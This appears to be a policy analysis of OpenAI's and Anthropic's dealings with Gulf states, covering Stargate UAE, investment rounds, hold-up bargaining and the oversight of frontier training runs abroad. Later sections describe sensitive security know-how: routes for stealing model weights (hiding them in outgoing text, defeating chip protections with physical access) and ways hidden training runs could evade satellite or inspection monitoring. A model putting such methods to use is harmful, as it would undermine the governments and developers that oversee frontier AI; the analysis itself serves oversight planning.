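In September 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had not signed a lease there (republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). No lease seems to have become public by early December, although G42 has finished the first two buildings.

In the meantime, OpenAI committed to a site in Ohio with its August lease. Nvidia will be that campus's only chip supplier, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*.

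OpenAI could be staying in the UAE despite the missing lease. At Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle rents the buildings and sells the computing to OpenAI. Under the same arrangement in Abu Dhabi, Oracle would sign the lease and OpenAI would only need a contract with Oracle. But if OpenAI had signed neither a lease nor a contract with Oracle, it would have much less to lose by leaving.

In early October OpenAI was also asking investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might together invest up to $10 billion. Some investors thought the valuation was too high. By October 22 OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and the American firm Coatue leading the round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Dina also cites a CNBC source who said OpenAI was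 negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE as well as investment.

On November 2 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who then watched the signing of four agreements. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* carries the official account:

- ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, describes this as a multi-year deal.
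- Abu Dhabi's government is translating some of its rules into a form that AI systems can read, so that officials can check permit applications against them. The first pilot, on food imports, is already running.
- Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.

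None of the four is a lease, and the official account gives no prices. The four make Abu Dhabi a larger customer of OpenAI without committing OpenAI to the campus.

OpenAI's food-import pilot runs on GPUs in data centers inside the UAE, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. OpenAI therefore already depends on Emirati land and power for some inference, but the announcements don't identify the data centers or the amount of capacity OpenAI uses.

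Four days after the ceremony, OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of its round, with MGX and SoftBank among the investors, according to Reuters's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). By November 12 the total had reached $15 billion, according to a social media post citing CNBC in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). No report attributes more than $10 billion to regional funds, though press coverage can make the Gulf's part sound larger. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, mentions the funds and a round of $20–30 billion, but they were discussing only a share of that round.

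The timing suggests that the investment, the computing and the customer contracts were discussed together, but no public evidence shows that any of them was a condition for the others.

Gulf money is useful to OpenAI but is far from its main source of funding. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in its previous round, which closed in March. All other investors, including those from the Gulf, supplied at most a tenth. A $10 billion investment is less than 2 percent of the roughly $600 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute by 2030.

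The Gulf's share matters more now because OpenAI has put off going public. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a listed company in 2027, but a month later Altman said going public now would be "ill-advised". Until it lists, OpenAI has to raise money privately, and few private investors can put in $10 billion at once.

### Who has the advantage before and after construction

Building a data center exposes a company to what economists call the hold-up problem. Before construction, the company can compare sites, and the host has to compete with places such as Ohio. Afterward, the company can't move the building, so whoever controls the power, permits or security can ask for better terms. The company may accept because leaving would cost even more.

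In a 1978 paper, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained that the stronger party can take up to the difference between what an asset is worth in its current use and what it would be worth in its next best one. A truck's owner is hard to exploit because the truck is worth almost as much on another road, but a data hall in the desert may be worth very little without the power line next to it, which would make its owner easier to exploit.

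Suppose an AI company pays for an entire 1 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, spending $10 billion on buildings and $30 billion on chips. Before construction, if cheap power is the site's only advantage, the host can't ask for more than the company would save on power, which is about $1.3 billion over five years at a discount of three cents per kilowatt-hour. Once the campus is running, leaving would mean abandoning the buildings and moving the chips. If the move took six months, the company would also lose about $12 billion in revenue, based on Carnegie's estimate of what AI data centers earn. The host could then ask for up to $22 billion before leaving became cheaper.

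| Who paid | What the company loses by leaving | What the host is left with |
|---|---|---|
| The company paid for everything | About $22 billion | Empty buildings that cost it nothing |
| The state paid for the buildings, the company for the chips | About $12 billion | $10 billion of its own money in empty buildings |
| The state paid for everything | Up to $12 billion, and much less if the company has spare capacity elsewhere | A $40 billion campus without a tenant |

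These are upper limits, because lost revenue isn't all lost profit and a host that used its full advantage once would find it very hard to attract another tenant.

Bargaining power has shifted from foreign companies to Gulf governments before. American oil companies developed Saudi Arabia's fields, but the kingdom secured half of the profits in 1950 and had bought the whole business by 1980. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon named this pattern the "obsolescing bargain", because the terms a company negotiates before investing become outdated once it has invested.

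The pattern is weaker for AI than for oil because of chips. An oil field can produce for decades after its foreign owners leave, but an AI campus needs new chips every few years and has to get them from American companies with the US government's permission. If a host government used its leverage against its tenant, the campus would stay valuable for one generation of hardware and then become increasingly outdated.

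G42 is paying for the buildings at Stargate UAE. If OpenAI really has no binding contract, it can now press G42 for lower rent on the finished ones, because G42 has already spent the money on them.

G42 can afford to wait a while for a deal. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to cost $7.6 billion. If buildings account for a quarter of that, or about $1.9 billion, keeping them empty would cost G42 around $10 million a month at 6 percent interest. The chips would cost about $5.7 billion and lose their value over roughly five years, or $95 million a month. Waiting would therefore cost about ten times as much once the chips arrived, and the added pressure to reach a deal would fall on whoever had bought them.

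State ownership, however, gives the tenant less protection from the government. A private landlord would object if the power company doubled its prices or an official withheld a permit, because the landlord would lose money too. In Abu Dhabi the state owns the power companies, and the man who controls the landlord is also the national security adviser. He could offer OpenAI a low rent and recover the money elsewhere in the relationship. If American investors take over most of G42, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised, the landlord would have more reason to side with its tenants.

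Companies can protect themselves with long contracts and foreign arbitration, or by ensuring that the host would also suffer. MGX's shares in OpenAI are supposed to provide the second kind of protection, since the fund loses money if OpenAI does. But $10 billion would buy only about 0.8 percent of OpenAI at its latest valuation. If an Emirati demand cost OpenAI's shareholders $10 billion, funds with that stake would lose $80 million, too little to be much of a deterrent. The UAE's promised investments in American data centers are a better safeguard, because they could be far larger and the US government could freeze them.

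### What the war has done to both sides

The war makes tenants more valuable to Gulf governments. AWS's sites are still disrupted and at least one private developer has stopped investing, so when a famous American company signs a contract in Abu Dhabi, it helps persuade others that they can still do business there. Altman's visit provided that reassurance while the Strait of Hormuz was still largely shut. OpenAI took on little risk by making it, since a company that sells services in the UAE has much less to lose there than one that owns a data center.

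The war could also leave Gulf governments with less to invest. The Goldman Sachs projections that CSIS published show Qatar losing a much larger percentage of its output than the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Qatar's economy is much smaller, though, so the dollar losses are similar, at around $30 billion in Qatar, slightly less in the UAE and slightly more in Saudi Arabia. The UAE's lost output would roughly equal the cost of building Stargate UAE.

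Lost output doesn't directly reduce the assets of the Gulf's funds, which have enough savings to cover several years of such losses. The danger for AI companies is that governments will ask the funds to pay for repairs, interceptors and pipelines before investing in AI.

The evidence for these projections is mixed so far. MGX has kept raising and investing money, Humain is going ahead, and so is Brookfield's venture with Qatar. The Qatar Investment Authority's slower spending in the spring fits the projections, since Qatar lost much of its LNG income. None of this is evidence that a Gulf fund has withdrawn from an AI company because of the war.

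Joseph Farsakh writes in his CSIS essay that Gulf governments will slow their investment or send it elsewhere if they come to doubt that American partnerships are worth the danger. In the same essay, he calls it unlikely that their search for autonomy will redirect their technology investment. The second claim has held up better, since MGX invested in OpenAI more than eight months into the war.

OpenAI cut its valuation by $150 billion and, by mid-November, had raised half of the $30 billion it wanted. Reuters reported that enthusiasm for AI companies had cooled in the previous month, and that some investors now valued Anthropic's planned stock market listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from $2 trillion. If the listing succeeds, Anthropic can raise money from the public and will depend less on any single fund.

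In December 2026 OpenAI probably has the stronger position on data centers, because it has a huge site in Ohio and G42 has new data halls to fill. Abu Dhabi probably has the stronger position on money. It therefore makes sense for Abu Dhabi to negotiate the two together and for OpenAI to negotiate them separately.

### Why Anthropic takes Gulf money

Anthropic used to be more selective. CNBC reported that Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. A company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares.

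In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without any of it. He accepted that the money would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a very hard rule for a business to follow.

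Amodei distinguished between taking money and building data centers. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because an authoritarian government that controlled part of the AI supply chain could use it for military power or as leverage over democracies. An investor with a purely financial stake would have no such control. He had hoped AI companies would collectively stay out of the region, but wrote that this had failed and that Anthropic, as one company among several, had to live with the result.

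As far as ownership goes, taking Gulf investment is different from building data centers in the Gulf. A fund with a small stake can't switch off a model, inspect its weights or outvote the other shareholders. Based on public information, Anthropic seems to have kept the two separate, since it took Qatari and Emirati money without announcing a Gulf campus.

Amodei recognized that a fund gains some soft power if it might invest again, because a company that hopes for more money will find it harder to refuse the fund's requests. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to things such as data centers. He planned to take what it could get without conditions, which he thought was still many billions, and to say no if an investor asked for more.

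That policy is easier to follow when other investors are eager. While its valuation was rising quickly, Anthropic could turn down a fund, but a company that had raised only half of its target would be under much more pressure to accept. Gulf investors' influence therefore depends more on how badly the company needs their money at the time than on the size of their stake.

### What a host could ask for

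**Access to models** is the best documented request. Abu Dhabi wanted its government and oil company to have OpenAI's models, running on machines inside the country. The November agreements provide for that, which puts model weights in the UAE. The arrangement looks like an ordinary purchase, since OpenAI sells similar services to many customers. A host with more leverage could ask for new models before other countries get them, or for its own copy of the weights. There is no public evidence that a Gulf government has asked OpenAI for either.

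**Priority in a shortage** is conjecture, but a government could reasonably want it. Suppose a 200 MW site reserved 50 MW for the Emirati government, and an attack disabled half the site's capacity. If the government kept its full 50 MW, its share of the working capacity would rise from a quarter to a half, and the site's other users would drop from 150 MW to 50 MW. A government that controls the site's electricity could take priority without a contract. OpenAI could limit the harm by serving its other customers from elsewhere.

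**Influence over content** has some supporting evidence. Early in 2026, Semafor reported that G42 was working with OpenAI on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE that might restrict some content. A company that wants to operate in a country usually has to follow its speech laws, whether or not it has a data center there. Gulf money or a Gulf campus would matter if the government asked for changes that went beyond its laws or affected users in other countries, but no such request is public.

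A government could also ask a company to relax its usage rules, for example to allow surveillance it normally forbids. According to the November announcement, Emirati officials still make the final decision on permits and can trace each assessment to a rule. Those safeguards are sensible for food imports, but OpenAI would learn little from them about how a security agency used the same model.

**Silence on policy** would be the hardest request to document, because an executive who chooses not to criticize an investor leaves no record. Amodei has continued to speak out on some export questions. At Davos in January 2026, after Anthropic had accepted Qatari money, he attacked the sale of advanced chips to China. That is weak evidence of independence, since Gulf funds had little reason to object. A better test would be whether he publicly opposed a large training cluster in Abu Dhabi while asking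 MGX for money.

The companies also have leverage once a government relies on their services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after the Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. When Abu Dhabi builds its permit system on OpenAI's models, it has to consider that OpenAI could cut off its services too. Abu Dhabi could then keep the translated rules and run them on another company's model, but replacing AI agents that ADNOC had used across its business for several years would take much longer.

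## Who can oversee a training run in the Gulf

No company seems to have announced a plan to train a frontier model in the Gulf, but the partners in Stargate UAE don't seem to have ruled it out, and the site's first two buildings have room for enough chips to do it. To oversee such a run, an outside authority would have to know it was happening, check how the company was conducting it and be able to stop it.

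### What companies and officials say the site is for

Most official statements describe inference. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in 2025, Abu Dhabi's media office promised "low latency inferencing", according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the full gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

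Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its AI chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The chips it had there, plus those it had licenses to ship, had the computing power of about 82,000 Nvidia A100s, or roughly 26,000 H100s. That is about a tenth of what Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE's first 200 MW, and too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

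OpenAI already runs inference in the UAE. By August 2026, some business customers could keep all the GPU work on their content inside the country, but in ChatGPT they could use only GPT-5.2, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. By late October, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna there, according to its *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. Neither was its most capable model by then. OpenAI is therefore putting newer weights in the UAE over time, but it doesn't seem to offer its best ones through this service.

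The phrase "frontier-scale compute" in OpenAI's announcement also suggests larger ambitions, though the announcement doesn't mention training. Soliman thinks a 500 MW campus could anchor regional cloud services and inference, while a 5 GW cluster starts to look like strategic infrastructure for training frontier models. If the UAE spreads the later phases across several locations, it may never have a single site of that size. But a developer can train a very capable model with much less than 5 GW.

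### How large a run 200 MW could support

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, though in practice they get perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, with the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, would perform about 10²⁰ operations a second.

| Size of the training run | First 200 MW | Full 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
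| 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act | 28 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law | 11 days | 35 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | 8 weeks | 1 week |

The two finished buildings could therefore train a model that would have been at the frontier in mid-2025. They would be slow at training the next generation, because xAI's Colossus 2 has about six times as much computing power and could do three months of their work in about 15 days. The full gigawatt would have more computing power than Colossus 2 has now, although the largest American sites will have grown by 2028.

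Training is also getting harder to separate from inference. In reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training, a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference. A developer could generate the attempts on chips in Abu Dhabi, send the results to Texas as text, adjust the weights there and send the new weights back. Anyone who wanted to ban frontier training in the Gulf would have to decide whether the ban covers this arrangement.

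### What Washington can do now

The people running a training job can monitor and stop it remotely. At an American company, most of those people are in the United States, so the easiest way to oversee a run in Abu Dhabi is probably through the company's head office.

No federal law requires the company to report the run. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An executive order from June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models before release, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

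Washington has shown that it can act against a developer anyway. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity risk. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Nolan that officials had first asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market and that the company had refused. Export controls were the only tool the government had. Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide, including in the United States, so the servers' location made no difference.

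That case involved finished models, whereas a model in training has no customers to cut off. Legal experts doubted that even the June order would have survived a court challenge. But export controls might apply more easily to a run in Abu Dhabi than to one in Texas. The developer would have to send its training code, and perhaps a partly trained model, to the UAE, and Commerce could try to require a license for that. A company that trains in Texas exports nothing until it sends the model or its code abroad.

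### The European Union and two American states

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company or its chips are. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission could learn of a run in Abu Dhabi before it ended. The act also requires developers of such models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure they run on against cyberattacks.

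The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through remote access, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can't order a company to stop training in Abu Dhabi. The act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a model that a company uses only for internal research might never be covered.

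California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering the run itself. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They also have to report serious incidents.

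In July 2025 the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, linked it to an expert group's "trust, but verify" approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law relies more on trust than on verification, since it gives no state official the power to enter a data center or halt a training run. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about two hours of revenue from 200 MW of AI chips by the Carnegie estimate.

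New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Training a model in Abu Dhabi wouldn't exempt OpenAI unless it also kept the model out of New York.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI laws are converging on published safety frameworks. A framework explains how a developer intends to manage its risks, but it doesn't have to list each training run or where it takes place, so someone who read all of OpenAI's framework might still not know that a run was under way in Abu Dhabi.

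### What the UAE can do

The UAE doesn't seem to have a law on frontier training. tbreak mentions a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, and rules that keep certain government, health and financial data inside the country. Those data rules don't address what a model can do after training.

The UAE nonetheless has the most direct way to stop a run. The state can send police into the data center or cut off its fuel and power, and it needs no AI law to do either. Checking the run would be harder, because a physical inspection can't show what the machines are computing. The state would need the company's records, or access to the system for its own engineers. The "digital embassy" proposals, which would place a foreign company's data under the laws of the company's home country, could make those records harder to demand.

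### The bills before Congress

As of December 4, 2026, none of the three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress had become law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. ArcaMax reported that the draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its core as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting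 Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it, but it still sets no binding safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest of the bills to controlling training itself, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a training run that began in Abu Dhabi in 2027 could be over by then.

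For a company thinking of moving its chips, the main question is what each rule attaches to:

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Attaches to | Could it stop a run in Abu Dhabi? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The European market | No, but it could keep the model out of Europe |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | The developer, if the model has a link to New York | No |
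| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The developer | Probably not, but it could block the finished model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | The model's release | Probably not, but the developer might be unable to release the result |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer | Perhaps, through limits on capabilities |
| Chip export licenses | In force, with exemptions | The place and the buyer | Yes, if the license has such a condition |
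| Emirati law and power supply | In force | The place | Yes |

By moving its chips, a company can escape only the rules that depend on where the computation happens. In the United States, those rules mostly cover zoning, noise, power and pollution. An American developer that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would avoid an Ohio town's ban on data centers, but it would still have to comply with nearly every law written about frontier AI.

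Location affects audits more than it affects the laws themselves. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, said he supports the FRONTIER Act because he wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers". A verifier could study a company's training records in San Francisco, but somebody would have to go to Abu Dhabi to confirm that the records covered every machine there.

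### What chip licenses can add

An American company can buy Nvidia chips for a site in Texas without a federal license. Until July 2026, it needed one to ship the same chips to the UAE, and the Commerce Department could attach conditions to that license. The US government could therefore impose more requirements on a data center in Abu Dhabi than on one in Texas.

It used this power mainly to prevent theft and misuse. Companies had to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements to get a license, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). In 2024 Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement, drafted in consultation with both governments, to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks. The U.S. Department of Commerce promised similar customer checks for the 5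 GW campus. Fortune (2025) reported that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, called the arrangement a new "Gold Standard" for securing models and chips.

None of these public descriptions mentions a requirement to report training runs. Commerce could have required advance notice of runs above a certain size, required access for inspectors, or banned frontier training. Any of these would have given it a power over runs in the UAE that it doesn't have over runs in the United States.

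The July rule removed most of that advantage in the UAE by exempting eight American companies and, until April 2027, G42. Commerce still has it in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, so it could more easily set conditions on a run at xAI's planned Saudi site than on an OpenAI run in Abu Dhabi.

### Protecting the weights from a state

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should withstand:

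| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals and small groups |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in most of their operations |
| 5 | The same agencies in their highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought no AI company could reach security level 5 without years of work and government help. Data centers in Texas and Abu Dhabi both have to withstand Chinese and Iranian spies, but in Abu Dhabi the host government could also try to steal a model's weights, and it has easier access than foreign spies do. The UAE's national security adviser controls the landlord, and Emirati police or firefighters can insist on entering. There is no public evidence that the UAE has attempted such a theft.

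Locks and guards can't fully solve this, because the guards work under Emirati law. Developers can encrypt the weights on the drives and keep the keys in another country. But the weights must be readable while the chips use them, so Nvidia's recent chips include features meant to let only the customer's own software read them. These measures help, but it is hard to defend against someone with physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University who had such access defeated similar protections on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

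A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A trillion-weight model takes up about 2 terabytes. Copying it out would take under three minutes at 100 gigabits per second, but 18 days at 10 megabits per second. A limit that tight would suit a training site better than an inference site, which has to send answers constantly. At an inference site serving a million users, a thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of the outgoing text could get them out in 12 days.

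A training site has to send out large saved copies of the model. The developer could send them over a separate link that connects only to its own storage abroad.

### When a site is hit or evacuated

Cutting the power erases the chips' working memory, but copies on the drives survive. An operator with enough time would send the latest saved copy abroad, withdraw the keys and shut down the machines. At the speeds described earlier, sending the copy takes about 20 minutes. A Shahed drone needs more than an hour to cross the Gulf to Abu Dhabi, so an early warning might leave enough time. A ballistic missile takes only minutes, so the operator has to save and send copies automatically throughout the run.

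After an evacuation, the building could contain thousands of working drives with only Emirati guards to watch them. If the encryption keys are kept abroad, someone who takes a drive can't read its data, but the site also can't restart if the undersea cables are cut. Keeping a second set of keys in Abu Dhabi would solve that problem, but it would make the weights easier to steal during an evacuation, when the fewest people are watching.

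The run could restart in Ohio the same day if the company had enough chips free there. A regulator that monitored buildings might then lose track of it. Monitoring the developer would prevent this, which is one of the better reasons to write oversight rules around companies.

### What satellites can count

Outsiders can use satellite images to see the halls, substations and cooling equipment of a large surface campus, and can estimate its power from the number and size of its fans. AIgazine, an AI news site, reports that Stargate UAE will have its own gas turbines, which should provide about 1 GW in the desert heat. Turbines give off hot exhaust, so infrared images might reveal when the site begins to draw a lot of power.

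Satellite images show little about what the chips are doing, and public ones can be a year out of date, as Epoch AI's images of this site were in November. Analysts also have to know where to look, and the campus's location wasn't publicly known until Iran's April video, according to Reuters.

The redesign would make counting harder. Eight 500 MW sites are easier to mistake for ordinary data centers than one huge campus, and outsiders would have to find all eight. An underground site would still have to shed its heat. Removing 500 MW by evaporation takes about 18,000 tonnes of water a day, and the alternative is a large field of fans. A frontier-sized bunker would therefore still be visible from above, although analysts might misjudge how many chips it held. A 20 MW military bunker, which could hold the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, would be much easier to miss.

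The UAE could keep the locations of its large AI sites from Iran by giving them only to American officials, in confidence. That would preserve government oversight but leave very little for independent researchers to check, though they now supply much of the public information about such sites.

### Inspections during a war

Inspectors inside a site could use much better evidence than satellite images, starting with power readings. A large training run usually draws nearly constant power day and night, while an inference site draws more when its users are awake. This pattern isn't reliable evidence, because an operator can fill quiet hours with other work, and reinforcement learning can look like either one.

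Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would give a record of its training runs to inspectors, who would check the fingerprints from a random sample of chips against it. If the developer had used 1 percent of its chips for a hidden run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips.

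The method works only if inspectors know about every chip and can reach the ones they choose. In a war, inspectors may have to leave, and a fire can destroy the recorded fingerprints along with the chips. If the chips are spread across a network of sites, inspectors would have to visit every site, and a random sample would still miss chips in a bunker that isn't on the list.

Remote checks could fill some of the gap. Chips could send their fingerprints every day to a server outside the region, so a strike would destroy only the most recent fingerprints. No public rule requires this at Stargate UAE.

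### Whether location or control of the developer matters more

Dario Amodei's worry about the leverage of an authoritarian host also applies to oversight. The host could demand access to a model, delay inspectors, or refuse to shut down a training run that another government considered dangerous. These risks are greater after the data center is built, because moving would then be expensive for the developer.

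The opposite view is that regulators should care much more about who controls the developer than about where its chips are. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June is good evidence for this, as are the laws and bills, nearly all of which would still apply to an American company training in Abu Dhabi. Training in the United States also offers less protection than it might seem to, since no federal law currently lets an official inspect or stop a run in Texas simply because the model looks dangerous.

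The second judgment is mostly right for a cooperative American company. The company's managers can give a regulator the same records and stop the run with the same command in either country, though the physical risks to the weights are greater in the Gulf.

If the company refused to cooperate, location would matter much more. American officials with a court order could enter a building in Ohio and have its power cut off. In Abu Dhabi they would need help from the UAE, which might have invested in the company or want the model for itself. Washington could threaten the company's executives, its American assets and its supply of new chips, but a run that needed only a few more weeks might finish before those threats worked.

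Control of the developer helps even less when the developer is Emirati. EnterpriseAM reported that the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trains its own models and opened a research lab in Silicon Valley in 2025. The lab gives American authorities some leverage over the university. An Emirati company without American staff or customers could be outside all the American laws and bills described here, and if it also stayed out of Europe, the EU AI Act wouldn't apply either. Washington's main leverage over such a company would be control of the company's chip supply.
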